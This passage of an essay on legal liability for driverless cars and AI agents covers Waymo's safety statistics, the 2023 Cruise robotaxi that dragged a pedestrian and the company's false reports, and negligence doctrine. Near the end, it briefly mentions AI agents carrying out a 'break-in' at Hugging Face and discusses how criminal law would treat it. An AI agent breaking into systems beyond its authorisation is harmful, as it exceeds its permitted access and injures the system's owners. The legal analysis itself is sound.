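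The studies do not yet cover enough miles to show much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had one or none in 56.7 million. Even if Waymo's cars had driven that far without a death, the 3/n bound from the section on consistency would allow a true rate of about 5 per 100 million miles, roughly four times the human rate.

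The results also compare Waymo with drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones, which is the wrong benchmark for British law. An earlier Waymo simulation used a closer one. It reconstructed a small set of fatal collisions in Arizona and replaced one of the drivers, first with a model of a human who is always attentive and never impaired, then with Waymo's software. When the replaced driver had to react to someone else's mistake, the model human avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. This lead is much narrower than the one over drivers in general, and it is based on a handful of crashes and Waymo's own model of an ideal human driver.

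Good results in Phoenix also don't show how well a car would drive in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that such results would carry over to London's complex road network, and Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport director, questioned the operators' safety claims in his evidence to the committee. Under the tenth draft principle, any comparison with human drivers should use similar places, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

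### The car that pulled over

The best-known failure of common sense by a driverless car happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her.

The car then set off again to pull over to the side of the road, dragging the woman about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor knock because it clears the road. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the system did not keep track of her. The engineers concluded that an attentive human would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

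It is partly a failure of perception, like miscounting boxes. But a person doesn't need to see someone under the car to keep the car stopped. If a pedestrian was in front of the bonnet a second ago, and the driver felt a bump and can no longer see her, almost any adult would get out and look.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident. Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid the federal road-safety regulator a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that left out the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

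The criminal fine was for what people at Cruise told the government, and no prosecutor had to decide what the car understood. Similarly, the British Act's heaviest penalties for the companies it regulates are for human conduct, namely withholding safety information from the government or giving it false information.

### The reasonable driver

In negligence law, too, what the defendant did matters more than what they were thinking. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, reports the lawyer Nathan Greenblatt's argument that courts should treat a self-driving car's accidents as they treat a human driver's. Greenblatt quotes a standard handbook on negligence, according to which a bad state of mind is neither necessary nor sufficient and "conduct is everything". In the United States, the obvious alternative to suing for negligence is to sue over a defective design,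 but Greenblatt says these cases settle for almost ten times as much as negligence claims, and that this holds the technology back.

The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because an injured person may have needed the money that a manufacturer saves on a settlement. But the approach has another advantage for victims. Proving a design defect usually means paying experts to analyze the software, while a video of a car moving off with a woman underneath may be enough to prove that it drove carelessly.

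Kingston doesn't settle on negligence, because he thinks liability depends on whether the law counts the software as a product or a service, what state of mind the offence requires, and whether the seller warned buyers about the system's limits. He also cites legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's suggestion that an AI program might itself be criminally liable for an offence such as speeding, which requires no guilty mind. Even then, Kingston expects the programmer to be the one found at fault.

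In *Position*, Rane (2024) argues that AI researchers should adopt negligence law's reasonable-person standard as a goal. She stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. She also thinks researchers focus too much on how many mistakes a system makes and too little on whether a sensible person might make them.

Two of Rane's cases bear on driverless cars. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack next to his neighbour's land and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. When it did, he argued that he was not clever enough to have known better. The court still held him to the standard of a reasonable person. Rane infers that a company can't excuse an AI system's erratic behaviour by pointing out that such systems are known to be erratic.

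In the other case, from 1949, a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A gasoline-soaked rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The company was still liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even though the rat was not. Cruise's engineers may never have imagined one car throwing a pedestrian under another, but the danger of moving a car with a person trapped beneath it is obvious.

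Judging conduct case by case can give a different answer from judging the fleet's overall record. A surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for leaving a swab inside a patient, and a company couldn't defend the dragging by showing that its cars crash less often than people do. Conversely, if a car hits someone whom no human driver could have avoided but better software would have, the company isn't liable under the reasonable-driver standard. A regulator who wants safer roads should probably care most about the fleet's record, while an injured person needs a rule about the particular accident.

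It is also not always clear which moment of the car's driving to judge. Kingston gives the example of a human driver who slows down on a street lined with parked cars outside a school, because children may run out. He thought an automated car would not do this unless someone had programmed it to. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. The car may well have reacted better than a person could once the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

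Negligence law can also leave victims without compensation. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) explains that under German law a business has to take only those precautions that are possible and reasonable. If it has taken them all and its system still hurts someone, there may be no fault for the victim to prove. Britain avoids this problem for cars by requiring the insurer to pay first.

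### From cars to other agents

Some of this would transfer easily to an AI trustee or repairs agent. The law could require a named company to answer for the system, approve the system for some jobs and not others, monitor it in service, and make it a crime to mislead the regulator. It could also release the human supervisor from blame only once the system had passed, which is fairer than blaming someone for failing to catch mistakes in work they had no real chance to check. Solum notes that American law has no limited kind of trustee. Creating one would require a change in the law, but the British Act shows how a legislature might write it.

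The same measurement would be much harder for trustees. Driving is one task with many human drivers to compare against, and serious crashes get recorded because they involve police, ambulances and insurance claims. Nobody keeps a comparable count of trustees' bad decisions. The nephew may not find out for ten years that the trustee paid the widow too much, and even then he and the widow may disagree about whether it was a mistake. Events such as a stock exchange closing are also too rare for any trial in real service to include enough of them.

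Some agents are easier to assess. An airline chatbot that handles refunds has a narrow job, written rules and human clerks to compare it with. An auditor could check a random sample of its answers against the policy, and testers could probably hold it to something like the careful and competent standard now.

An agent's limits are also harder to define than a car's. Mayrhofer describes an automated car that meets an unfamiliar road sign in a new country and causes an accident, where a human might have stopped and asked a pedestrian what the sign meant. The British scheme could reduce that risk by authorising the car only for roads whose signs it can interpret. But someone who asks a general-purpose agent to "sort out the flat" has not specified where the job ends. A car that cannot handle a situation can also usually stop somewhere safe, although the Cruise accident shows that even this can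 go badly wrong. The repairs agent has no equivalent option, because the ceiling will come down if it does nothing.

The legal fiction at the centre of the Act would also work less well. Applying it to the Hugging Face break-in would mean asking whether the agents did something that would have been a crime if a person had done it, assuming that nothing can be proved about that person's mental state. The American hacking statute and its British equivalent both require knowledge, so on that assumption even a blatant break-in would not be an offence. Fraud and insider dealing raise the same difficulty. To use the fiction for agents like these, a legislature would have to write new rules that forbid the conduct itself, whatever the state of mind, or let courts use evidence of functional intent in place of proof of a mental state.
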